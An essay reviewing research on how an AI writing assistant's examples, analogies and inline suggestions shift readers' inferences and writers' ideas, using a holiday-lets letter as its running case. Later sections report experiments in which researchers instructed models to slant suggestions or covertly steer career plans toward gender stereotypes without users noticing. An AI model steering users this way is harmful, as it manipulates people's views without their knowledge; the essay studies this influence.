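The user can correct this, because an example reaches the councillor only if the user keeps it. Suppose everyone who meant the narrow claim keeps the example of the investor's flat, and so do four in five of those who meant the broad claim. A councillor who sees it in the letter should then raise the probability of the narrow reading from 0.30 to 0.35. The example is more informative about scope the more carefully users check that it covers what they mean, and almost uninformative if they keep it because the story is well told.

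Readers of persuasive writing may also be warier than students in a guessing game. A councillor who receives many letters probably expects campaigners to pick the worst case they can find, and investors' flats may well be the worst case even for people who object to every let. She would then read the claim less narrowly, but also give the example less weight as evidence. A study could test these ideas by giving two groups of readers the same letter, telling one group that the writer chose the example and the other that an assistant supplied it. If the teaching model holds for these readers, the first group should read the claim more narrowly.

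### How common the event seems

A claim's scope is the set of cases it covers. Readers also form an impression of how often what the example describes happens, and a vivid example can distort that impression even when the text gives the true frequency. Communication researchers who study exemplification call the example an exemplar and the stated frequency a base rate.

The experiments typically vary the cases and the base rates separately. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), for example, used versions of a magazine report on carjacking in which the cases ranged from minimally to extremely distorted and the base rates were either precise or imprecise. This design can show whether exact figures keep readers from being misled by an unrepresentative selection of cases.

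Other experiments suggest that the protection is limited. *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) reviews studies in which exemplars influenced people even when a single case contradicted the base rate, and even when the researchers had told them that the cases were atypical. The influence persisted when the language and pictures were equally vivid throughout. According to *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes* (Springer and Harwood, 2014), Brosius and Bathelt found in 1994 that audiences judged majority opinion largely by how many of the people featured were on each side.

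Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave found in *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* that ordinary people giving their opinion in the news influenced viewers more than experts speaking on the same issue, and that viewers saw them as more representative of public opinion. Ostfeld and Mutz add that a person's testimony has more effect when it is quoted directly than when a reporter paraphrases it. An assistant that quotes an invented tenant may therefore add persuasive force that the user never asked for.

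Across 26 comparisons with 5,480 people in total, messages with exemplars were modestly more persuasive than messages with base rates or no exemplar (average effect size 0.26). Another pooled analysis found that exemplars mostly affect judgments of how common something is or what the public thinks. Its overall result became less secure when the analysis accounted for several measurements often coming from the same study.

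An example can make a claim seem narrower, as the size principle predicts, and also make a problem look bigger, as these findings suggest. The councillor might conclude both that the user objects only to investor-owned flats and that investors own most of the city's holiday flats. If a draft says "a few owners have evicted tenants" and then describes one eviction for a whole paragraph, she may not remember the word "few".

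### Who gets the blame

The best-known work on single cases and blame is by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who distinguished episodic television news, which presents an issue through a particular person or event, from thematic news, which presents general evidence. In a study of poverty, some participants watched news about a particular person or family in hardship, while others watched reports from which Iyengar had cut every appearance of a poor person. *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (Iyengar, 1996) summarises this research and concludes that episodic news leads viewers to hold private individuals responsible for national problems such as poverty and terrorism, drawing attention away from governments.

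Politicians had expected the opposite. Ronald Reagan complained when the networks interviewed "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, because he assumed that such a story would make viewers blame him more than a general report on unemployment would.

The evidence for Iyengar's conclusion is weaker than its fame suggests. Ostfeld and Mutz explain that the clips came from real broadcasts, so the two versions differed in much more than the presence of a person. A report about an unemployed black man might be paired with one that didn't indicate who the unemployed were. The results also varied widely by issue. Springer and Harwood report that the differences were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

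Springer and Harwood then ran their own experiment, with 197 American students. All but a control group read an article arguing that Social Security, the US public pension programme, should be abolished. One version relied on statistics. The other two each told the story of a retiree who favoured abolition. One retiree was a 73-year-old chief executive leaving work by choice, and the other was a 65-year-old with a high-school education whose memory problems were forcing him to retire. All three versions had the same number of arguments, the same background information and similar language.

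Students who read about either retiree were more likely to favour abolition than those who read the statistics. The chief executive's story, but not the other man's, did this partly by making them see retirement as each person's own responsibility. The researchers had meant the chief executive to contradict stereotypes of old age and the other man to fit them, but students rated the two as equally typical of older people, so typicality probably doesn't explain the difference. The chief executive could clearly provide for himself, which may be why his story made self-reliance seem a reasonable expectation.

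Contrary to Iyengar's findings, research on charitable giving finds that people tend to offer more help to one identified victim than to a group with the same problem. These studies are better controlled because researchers can change only a few words, for example by replacing "dozens of women" with "Jill" in a sentence about a rare disease. People also punish wrongdoers more harshly when they have a particular individual in mind.

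Ostfeld and Mutz suggest that similarity between reader and victim explains much of the disagreement. They tested this in a survey experiment on immigration policy with a national sample of white Americans. Identifying the victims in a news story made readers more supportive of policies that would help them, but only when the victims closely resembled the reader. When the victims did not, readers supported those policies less than if they had read an otherwise identical story that identified nobody. People readily blame circumstances for their own troubles, and they seem to do the same for people like themselves.

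When an assistant invents an evicted tenant, it usually has to invent a name, an age and a job too, and the user may accept these details as harmless. On Ostfeld and Mutz's account, such details could determine whether a particular reader blames the landlord or wonders why the tenant didn't find somewhere cheaper. Iyengar's results don't transfer directly to the eviction story because, unlike most of the poverty reports, it contains both a victim and a wrongdoer. The findings on punishment suggest that many readers would want to penalise the landlord.

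The general size of these effects on blame is unclear. Researchers were still collecting studies for a pooled estimate in June 2024, when they posted the message *Meta-analysis of episodic frames/exemplars/case reports/human interest frames and responsibility attributions* (2024). For political framing more broadly, *Real, but Limited* (2022) found negligible effects on behaviour, and only small effects in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. Those studies are closer to the situation of a councillor who reads letters from both sides than to that of a friend who reads only the user's post.

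### Stories against statistics

A user who distrusts single cases might ask the assistant for a statistic instead. Researchers have compared the two for decades and found that, on average, they differ very little in persuasiveness. In an early meta-analysis of 15 investigations, Allen et al. found statistics slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.101, or about 1% of the variation in people's responses. A larger analysis of 65 pairs of messages and 13,113 participants found no reliable difference, with a correlation of 0.016 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.045.

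An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. In health campaigns, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) also found that stories strengthened people's intentions, as well as their sense of risk. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers and concluded that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when readers are emotionally engaged, for example because the issue affects them or involves a severe threat. In an argument about holiday lets, an anecdote could therefore persuade a tenant who fears eviction more than it would persuade a councillor from another district.

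A story's persuasive effect also depends on its medium. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) covered 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found that stories had a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.063. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones did not. If health messages are a guide, an assistant that adds an anecdote to a letter may add less persuasive force than the user expects.

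Stories look much more persuasive when compared with no message than when compared with another message that has equivalent content. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments with film, television and radio in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved attitudes by 0.276 standard deviations in the intended direction. In 14 comparisons with other messages of equivalent content, they found no significant difference, although with so few comparisons they could have missed a modest one. Much of a story's effect may therefore come from its content, which a plainer text could also convey.

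Nearly all these comparisons measure whether people moved towards the message's position, so they can't show whether a story gave people different reasons for holding it than a statistic did.

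## How analogies and metaphors bring in new premises

An eviction that makes room for tourists is a case of holiday letting, so the reader only has to decide how far to generalise from it. An analogy takes its case from a different subject. If an assistant compares holiday lets to an invasive plant, the reader has to decide which facts about invasive plants are meant to apply to lets. The familiar case is the source of the analogy, and the case under discussion is its target. A metaphor such as "crime is a beast" makes the same kind of comparison in fewer words. Writers seldom list the facts they want to carry over, and readers may carry over some that the writer would reject.

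Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read texts written by researchers. The participants did not write anything with an AI, and a language model supplied the analogies in only one of the studies below.

### How readers fill the gaps

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, a theory of analogy. Its central idea is that people match the relations in two cases and pay much less attention to whether the things themselves look alike. Researchers still disagree about parts of the theory but generally accept this idea, according to the entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

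Suppose the user who wants limits on holiday lets, because neighbours no longer know each other, asks for something more vivid, and the assistant adds, "Holiday lets are an invasive species: once they take hold, the life of a street disappears." (This is a constructed example.)

The reader begins by aligning the two cases. A flat looks nothing like a weed, but the same relation holds in both:

DISPLACES(plant, native plants)

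DISPLACES(lets, residents)

Matching the relations also determines that the lets correspond to the plant and the residents to the native plants it displaces. Each thing can have only one counterpart, so the lets can't also stand for the gardener. Counterparts must also have the same role, so the residents can't be the ones doing the displacing.

People could match many relations in a comparison, but they prefer those that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. Gentner calls this systematicity. Invasive plants have Latin names, but nothing else in the comparison depends on that, so people don't carry it over. Insects that fed on the native plants decline because those plants are displaced, and this decline matches the user's point about neighbours quite well.

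The reader then completes the pattern. Most people think they know why an invasive plant displaces others:

CAUSE(SPREADS UNAIDED(plant), DISPLACES(plant, native plants))

The draft doesn't explain how lets come to displace residents, so the target has a gap:

CAUSE(?, DISPLACES(lets, residents))

The reader fills the gap by copying the missing relation from the source and replacing "plant" with "lets". The resulting claim, "lets spread unaided", is a candidate inference. The reader can carry over the usual remedy for an invasive plant in the same way.

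| Invasive plant | Holiday lets | Who supplied the statement about lets |
|---|---|---|
| It displaces native plants | They displace residents | The user, more or less |
| Insects that fed on the native plants decline | Neighbours no longer know each other | The user |
| It spreads without anyone's help | They spread without anyone's help | The reader, from the analogy |
| It grows back, so people must remove all of it | They will return, so the city must remove all of them | The reader, from the analogy |

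*Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference* (Smith and Gentner, 2010) describes candidate inferences as completing whichever case starts with less structure. A one-sentence draft has very little structure, so an analogy can add a lot to it.

In Toulmin's terms, "lets spread unaided" is a new ground, and "a city should remove whatever spreads by itself" is a new warrant. The claim changes too, because nobody sets an acceptable amount of Japanese knotweed, and the cap on lets that the user asked for now looks half-hearted.

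The new premise is also mostly false. A flat becomes a holiday let because an owner decides to offer it, a booking site lists it and the city allows it. The analogy leaves out all three, so it can change who seems responsible, as a single-case story can. The premise may be partly true, since a street that loses residents could become less attractive to those who remain, and more of them might sell to investors. But the user would need evidence for that claim about how streets change.

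Readers may also draw different inferences, because they can only carry over what they believe about the source. An ecologist who knows that land managers often settle for containing an established species might infer something closer to a cap. Neither the assistant nor the user can control which inference a reader draws.

### Remembering what the text never said

Experiments on memory suggest that readers often confuse candidate inferences with what they have read, so even a careful councillor might not think to check the letter, which never proposed removing every let.

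Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, asked 48 undergraduates to read about a public debate over either legalising marijuana or using public money to help professional sports teams build stadiums. Half the texts ended with an analogy. The marijuana text described the prohibition of alcohol, and the stadium text described people who raised the price of generators during an ice storm that had cut off the power. The texts with analogies said that the two situations could be compared but left readers to work out how.

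A week later, 44 of the students returned and wrote down everything they could remember. Blanchette and Dunbar looked for statements that the text had made only about the source but that students now recalled as being about the target, such as that banning marijuana lets criminal organisations take over its production. Among students who had read an analogy, 57% (13 of 23) recalled at least one such statement. So did 24% (5 of 21) of those who had read no analogy, presumably because some of these ideas are common knowledge. The analogy therefore seems to have raised the share by about 33 percentage points.

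Some students had read a three-page text with arguments on both sides, and others a single paragraph. With the long text, the rates were 75% with an analogy and 25% without. With the short one, they were 36% and 20%, which is not a significant difference. Each group had only about a dozen people, so it is unclear whether length matters. However, readers of the long text were significantly less likely to mention the analogy (17%, compared with 64% for the short text), and many of them remembered an inference without the comparison it came from.

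The analogy had no significant effect on the students' opinions about marijuana or stadiums, but with 44 people the study could easily have missed a modest one.

*Representational Change and Analogy* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2002) reports four experiments with a recognition test. Participants read about a target and then about a possible source. Later they saw a mixture of sentences from the text, new sentences and inferences from the analogy, and they wrongly recognised the inferences as part of the target description. This happened after different delays, with an unfamiliar topic, and when the source and target had little in common on the surface, as with plants and flats. Reading times suggest that people drew the inferences while reading about the source, so the test probably didn't prompt them.

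Disliking an inference doesn't seem to stop people from misremembering it as something they read. In two later experiments, participants read a passage about the role and status of gay people in society, and half then read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handed people. Those who read the analogy were more likely to mistake its inferences for statements from the passage, while the two groups did about equally well on other kinds of statement. Participants with more positive attitudes towards gay people thought the analogy was sounder, but there was no sign that attitudes affected the memory errors. A councillor who thinks the invasive-species line is silly might therefore still remember the letter as calling for removal.

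People can transfer facts between texts that nobody has told them to compare. In another experiment, 20 students read nine short stories, including one about a wealthy widow who died in suspicious circumstances. In one version, her niece flew in after hearing the news. In the other, the niece had been in the same city and left. A later story described the death of a wealthy man whose nephew "immediately bought a ticket and flew to Rio de Janeiro", without explaining whether he was arriving or fleeing. About 20 minutes after reading, students said that a fact had been in the later story 72.5% of the time when it fitted the version of the widow's story they had read, and 25% of the time when it fitted the other version. They reported no awareness that they had used one story to understand another. Each student answered only four questions of this kind, so the rates are rough.

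This last result matters for ordinary examples as well as analogies. If an assistant describes an eviction in one street and the user then describes their own street in vaguer terms, a reader may fill in the missing details from the assistant's example.

### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

An extra premise matters more if it changes what people want done. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighbourhoods. The others read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

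Of those who had read about a beast, 74% wanted Addison to favour enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest favoured reform, such as looking for root causes or improving schools or the economy. These answers fit the idea of completing a pattern, since they resemble the answers to a separate survey in which 28 people said how they would deal with a real beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, and everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread.

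Four online experiments followed. When the reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", enforcement was still more popular among people who read "beast" (71% against 54%). When people instead gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report without the metaphor, the difference disappeared (64% and 65%), so thinking about beasts wasn't enough on its own to raise support for enforcement.

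Thibodeau and Boroditsky then asked people to choose what to investigate before recommending a policy. Of those who had read about a beast, 40% chose the police or prisons over schools or the economy, compared with 22% of those who had read about a virus. A user who adopts an assistant's metaphor and looks for supporting facts might likewise search only the areas the metaphor suggests. In the last experiment, the metaphor came at the end of the report and had no significant effect (31% and 36%). This suggests that the metaphor works by changing how people read the sentences that follow it, such as the one about the city's weakened "defense systems".

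When the researchers asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most, 3% named the metaphor in the first experiment, and between 7% and 15% did in the later ones that used a metaphor. Most people pointed to the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that the influence is covert, but they asked only for the most influential part. Somebody could notice the metaphor, give it some weight and still reasonably name the murder rate. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) provides better evidence, because it found an effect even among people who could not remember the metaphor.

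### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these experiments had no neutral version, so they could not show whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. The rest of the crime report also contained words such as "succumbed", which could support either metaphor. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime "a problem", and wrote a second set of reports without the supporting metaphors. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants after exclusions.

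Participants ranked five measures against crime and were scored on how many of their top two were enforcement measures. In the largest experiment, the average scores were 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". None of the four experiments found a significant effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting words. The three smaller experiments were unlikely to detect a small effect, but the researchers chose the sample size of the largest to detect one.

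Reading about crime did seem to affect people's answers. In the two experiments that also asked people to rank the measures beforehand, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever word people had read. Part of the rise may be due to a change in the question, which was first about large cities in general and then about the city in the report. Still, the subject of a passage may influence readers more than its metaphors do. An assistant that illustrates a point about town planning with a burglary could make readers want more policing without using any metaphor.

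Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the null result depended on counting one of the five measures as enforcement, as both teams had done. That measure combined neighbourhood watches with community outreach. People in an earlier survey had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new sample in 2014 rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform, then combined 350 people from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with 526 new participants. In this combined sample, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers made enforcement their first choice. Under the old classification, beast readers in the same data had chosen enforcement less often than virus readers.

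That gap is weak evidence, because a plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16. The reply reports a significant effect (p = 0.041), but it comes from a statistical model that allows the metaphor's effect to differ between men and women. In such a model, the reported figure applies to women, and the estimates for men come to almost exactly zero.

The reply also reports a stronger result, which doesn't depend on how the measures are classified. Beast and virus readers chose differently among the five measures (p = 0.003), mainly because 31.6% of virus readers chose neighbourhood watches and outreach, compared with 20.3% of beast readers. So the metaphor probably did change what people chose. Whether it changed their choices in the way the theory predicts depends on whether readers thought of a neighbourhood watch as policing or prevention.

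Thibodeau and Boroditsky then removed the ambiguous option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and educational reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor (p = 0.039). This gap of 7.6 percentage points is less than half the 18-point gap in the original experiment.

### What is left of the effect

The two teams were arguing about a single text. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants and found that metaphorical messages moved people 0.11 standard deviations more than non-metaphorical ones. It left out the experiments in *Metaphors We Think With*, which had no neutral version, but included the four by Steen and colleagues.

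The average combines two kinds of message. In 55 of the experiments, researchers changed metaphorical words, as an assistant might by calling lets an invasive species. The average effect in these experiments was 0.04, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 52nd percentile. The other 36 used a metaphorical idea to organise a whole text, for example by covering an election as a contest of strategies, and their average effect was 0.22. These texts may contain no figurative words, and they differ from the comparison texts in many other ways, so the metaphor may not explain all of the larger effect.

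These modest figures may still be slightly too high. The average was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although the difference was not quite significant.

Analyses that go beyond politics also find small effects. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) reports a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change, and a later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found 0.09. Sopory and Dillard's figure rises to 0.42 for a single, novel metaphor that comes early in a message about something familiar. An assistant that opens a letter about housing with an unusual comparison would meet these conditions. But the 0.42 estimate needs caution because it covers such a narrow set of messages, especially since it is so much higher than the others.

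Brugman and colleagues draw a distinction more relevant to borrowed premises, between beliefs (what is true, who is to blame, how big a threat is) and attitudes, such as support for a policy. Metaphorical words moved beliefs by 0.27 standard deviations and attitudes by only 0.03. The estimate for beliefs comes from 16 experiments and could plausibly be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.48, but the pattern fits Blanchette and Dunbar's finding that students remembered new "facts" about marijuana without detectably changing their minds about legalising it. An assistant's metaphor may therefore have little effect on how many readers want limits on holiday lets, but more on what they think lets are like.

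### When an analogy helps, and what a stated difference does

Analogies teach by the same process that brings in a false premise. Someone who understands one system can apply much of that understanding to another at once, which may be much quicker than learning the new system piece by piece. The encyclopedia entry describes two cases in which learners had help with the comparison. Middle-school students learned algebra better when they explicitly compared worked examples, and third-graders understood day and night better when they were taught which parts corresponded.

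People are also bad at finding deep analogies for themselves. In one study in the same entry, participants had to argue persuasively using an analogy, and the researchers had written scenarios that matched films the participants had seen. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. An assistant could help here, because a user worried about flats is unlikely to think of fisheries or antibiotics.

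People may not be good at judging the analogies they receive. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) tested analogies written by language models on students learning physics and biology. For wave-particle duality and one question about blood sugar, the kind of help students received was associated with their confidence but not with their accuracy. The study tested several concepts and questions, so these results could be chance, but confidence and accuracy were nearly unrelated in every group. The researchers concluded that the analogies were not yet suitable for students working unsupervised. The models available in early 2025 were much weaker than today's, though better analogies wouldn't necessarily make students better at noticing the bad ones. The students were also learning accepted science, where a wrong inference can be checked against a right answer. No experiment from 2025 or 2026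 has turned up in which a model adds an analogy to someone's argument and researchers test which premises readers take from it.

Structure mapping suggests a simple way to limit unwanted inferences. A candidate inference is only a guess, and people can reject it if it contradicts something they know about the target. (It should also fit the rest of the mapping and, where there is a goal, be relevant to it.) The user could therefore supply the contradicting fact: "Unlike an invasive plant, a holiday let does not spread by itself. Each one exists because an owner chose to let it and the city allowed it." The gap in the target now has an answer:

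CAUSE(OWNERS CONVERT(homes, lets), DISPLACES(lets, residents))

Once the cause is stated, the case for removal also loses its support, because it relied on the idea that lets would grow back. If owners' decisions are the cause, limiting those decisions could be enough. A general disclaimer such as "no analogy is perfect" wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't state the cause.

Working through the comparison should make the relevant difference easier to find. People tend to notice differences that play the same role in both cases, so asking what makes the plant spread and what makes lets spread leads fairly directly to the owners. A difference with no role in the argument, such as plants being alive, wouldn't block the inference.

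Readers may still remember an analogy's inference after the text has corrected it. Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, argue that people first project an inference and then use causal reasoning to evaluate it. If so, a reader may already have imagined lets spreading by themselves before reaching the correction. Putting the facts about owners first seems safer, and the crime experiments partly support this, since the metaphor had no significant effect when it came last. But the analogy also came last in Blanchette and Dunbar's 1999 study, and students' recall still included its inferences a week later. The two results don't strictly conflict, because that study used a whole paragraph as its analogy instead of one word, and measured memory instead of choices. Together they suggest that a writer shouldn't rely on position alone.

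Readers can also do some of this for themselves. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that framing effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue. A councillor who knows how the city licenses lets would probably see the problem with the plant comparison at once, but a resident who has never thought about licensing doesn't know enough to contradict it.

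Sometimes it is better to replace an analogy than to correct it. Overfishing would fit the user's argument more closely. Each boat takes only a few fish, no single owner need be at fault, and the harm comes from the total catch, so the natural remedy is a quota. But this analogy brings in its own premise, that the stock recovers once the boats catch less. Residents who have moved away may not return after the city caps the number of lets, and the letter would need to say so.

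## How suggestions redirect what the writer thinks of next

The user sees an example or analogy before the reader does, often while still working out what to say. Most of the evidence on how this affects the user's thinking comes from studies of inline suggestions that researchers deliberately slanted. The rest comes from studies of story writing, career planning, sketching and number-guessing. None of these studies isolates the effect of illustrative examples, although the assistants suggested examples among other things.

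### Three stages of reactive writing

In Flower and Hayes's classic psychological account of writing, people search their memory for something to say, put it into words and then judge the result. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) argues that inline suggestions change this order, so that writers first judge a sentence the assistant produced and then turn to their own memories. The paper calls this reactive writing.

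Researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3 had offered text whenever the writer stopped typing for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed it to be either positive or critical about social media, and assigned the two versions at random. Right after the task, an interviewer replayed the session, paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the participant had been thinking.

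In the first stage, the suggestion captures the writer's attention. Participants began with their own memories, such as making friends during the pandemic or a wife losing friends over political arguments. Then a suggestion appeared, often before they had finished framing a sentence. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one participant, a trained writer. "I'm reading the sentence." This participant had planned to open with an overview, but the assistant went straight to examples, and the participant ended up typing quickly to keep suggestions from appearing.

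Participants then decided whether to include a suggestion by asking themselves whether they agreed with it, which several found easier than working out what they thought. Some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they had planned to write. One who already thought social media was harmful remarked, "I probably would've given a different reason why its harmful." This is the holiday-let problem in a real session, since the writer supported their own claim with the assistant's reason. Another had meant to write mostly about benefits but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

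Most participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But Bhat and colleagues point out that participants had no control over which ideas the assistant showed them.

In the last stage, writers personalised the sentences they had accepted. They shortened them, swapped in their own words and added experiences, but usually kept the main idea. One participant had intended to write about how social media helps people with particular interests, such as a hobby or a philosophical debate. They accepted a more general sentence about connecting people all over the world, felt a need to explain why they had said it, and wrote about their own life. Readers would rightly find such a passage personal, but the writer had searched their memory for examples to fit a generalisation the assistant had supplied.

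Even when participants rejected a suggestion and kept their own opinion, it sometimes determined what they wrote about. One participant, who was critical of social media but had the positive assistant, deleted its suggestions and then argued against them. Another wrote negatively about the topic of an unwelcome suggestion because it "made me want to push back at it".

### Do the suggestions cause the change of topic?

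To see whether the pattern held more widely, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. It used the same topic and a similar slanted assistant, and writers' opinions also shifted in it. After removing faulty records and outliers, Bhat and colleagues had 1,291 sessions, of which 462 had no assistant, 423 had the positive assistant and 406 had the critical one. Language models sorted the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness, privacy and addiction.

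People writing with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were visible for roughly 110 seconds. If the assistant had responded to the pauses of people writing alone, its suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds. The extra time presumably went into reading and judging the suggestions.

Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. When only text they typed themselves was counted, they had 1.65 times the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures are not multiples of probability. If 20% of people who saw no suggestion about addiction wrote about it, 3.97 times the odds would mean about 50%, and 1.65 times would mean about 29%.

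These ratios could be well above 1 even if the suggestions had no influence. The assistant reads the draft before continuing it, so someone who types that teenagers can't put their phones down will probably get a suggestion about addiction. The analysis totals suggestions and text over the whole session, so this person counts as having seen a suggestion on the topic and written about it, whichever came first. Some topics are also common in both people's writing and models' output, and people who write for longer have more time to see suggestions and cover topics. The formula for the two ratios doesn't adjust for any of this.

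The random assignment provides better evidence. Compared with people writing alone, those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays. So the assistants changed what the essays were about. But the essays include sentences accepted from the assistants, so some of the change is copying, which is weak evidence of what writers thought of next. A better test would compare only the typed text, topic by topic, across the randomly assigned groups. That test might understate the effect, because someone who has accepted a sentence about addiction has less need to type one.

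Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal" and say that its strongest implications concern assistants with an opinion. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and few products interrupt as often as this one did. The interviews show how a suggestion can redirect a writer, and the experiment shows that slanted assistants change the topics of essays. It is still uncertain how much they affect writers' own ideas.

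### Randomised tests with stereotypes

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, avoided part of this problem by randomising the slant separately for every story, so the writer's draft could not determine which slant they got. They asked 414 people to continue seven story openings on a phone, and 340 of them saw single-word suggestions like those on an ordinary phone keyboard. The suggestions for a story might follow a gender stereotype, for instance by making a new president a man, or go against one.

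In some scenarios, suggestions that went against a stereotype led to more stories that did the same. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. A writer's expectations can outweigh a suggestion. Suggestions probably have more influence over a user who has no particular case in mind, as is usual for someone who asks for an example.

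A more recent study, *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), used a chat assistant, which is closer to how people now ask for examples. The researchers gave 123 undergraduates a short biography of another student and asked them to write that person's career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. The researchers randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutrally instructed model, or with a model instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs without saying so. Students with a model had to send it at least three messages.

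A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic (about independence, goals or achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). The researchers also checked whether more than 60% of American workers in the recommended job shared the subject's gender.

| Students wrote with | Agentic share, man's plan | Agentic share, woman's plan | Gap | Plans with a stereotyped career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
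| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71.4% |

The biased assistant lowered the agentic share in plans for women but had no significant effect on plans for men. When the biased model wrote career plans by itself, 74.0% had a stereotyped career, which is very close to the rate in the students' plans.

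The two biographies in a pair contained the same experiences, so the plans differed partly in which experiences they used. Hossain and colleagues show one pair in which the man's plan features his achievements, while the woman's leaves those out and features her work with other people. Such experiences are grounds for a career recommendation, so a biased selection of them will support a different conclusion even if each one is true of the person.

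None of the 83 students who used a model reported noticing anything unusual. Students with the biased model rated its influence on their recommendation at 3.50 out of 5 on average, slightly below the 3.71 for the neutral model.

The study shows that an assistant can pass on a bias the researchers gave it, but not how often ordinary assistants do this. The researchers also tested only one model, 72% of the students were men, and the scores count every sentence in a plan, whether the student or the model came up with the idea. There is only weak evidence for Hossain and colleagues' suggestion that a neutral assistant may even reduce stereotyping. None of the differences between the neutral group and the group without AI was significant, and the smaller gap came mostly from men being described as less agentic.

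### Anchoring and fixation

Psychologists studied the influence of a first idea long before writing assistants existed. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a random percentage and then estimated what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) reports that the median estimate was 45% among people who saw 65 and 25% among people who saw 10, even though they knew the number was random. This influence of a first value on later judgments is called anchoring, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts it among the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions.

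Experience doesn't seem to remove a suggestion's influence. The Transmitter describes a study in which estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, valued properties after seeing an asking price that the researchers had altered. The price influenced the agents as much as it influenced students, but unlike the students, who admitted this, the agents largely denied it. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews who felt fully in control may also have been influenced without realising it.

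A suggestion can also have more influence when it comes before other information. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made numerical estimates after seeing an anchor either before or after some background information. The researchers divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so 0 means that a person repeated the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved towards a language model's answer after consulting it, even though they had already made their own guesses.

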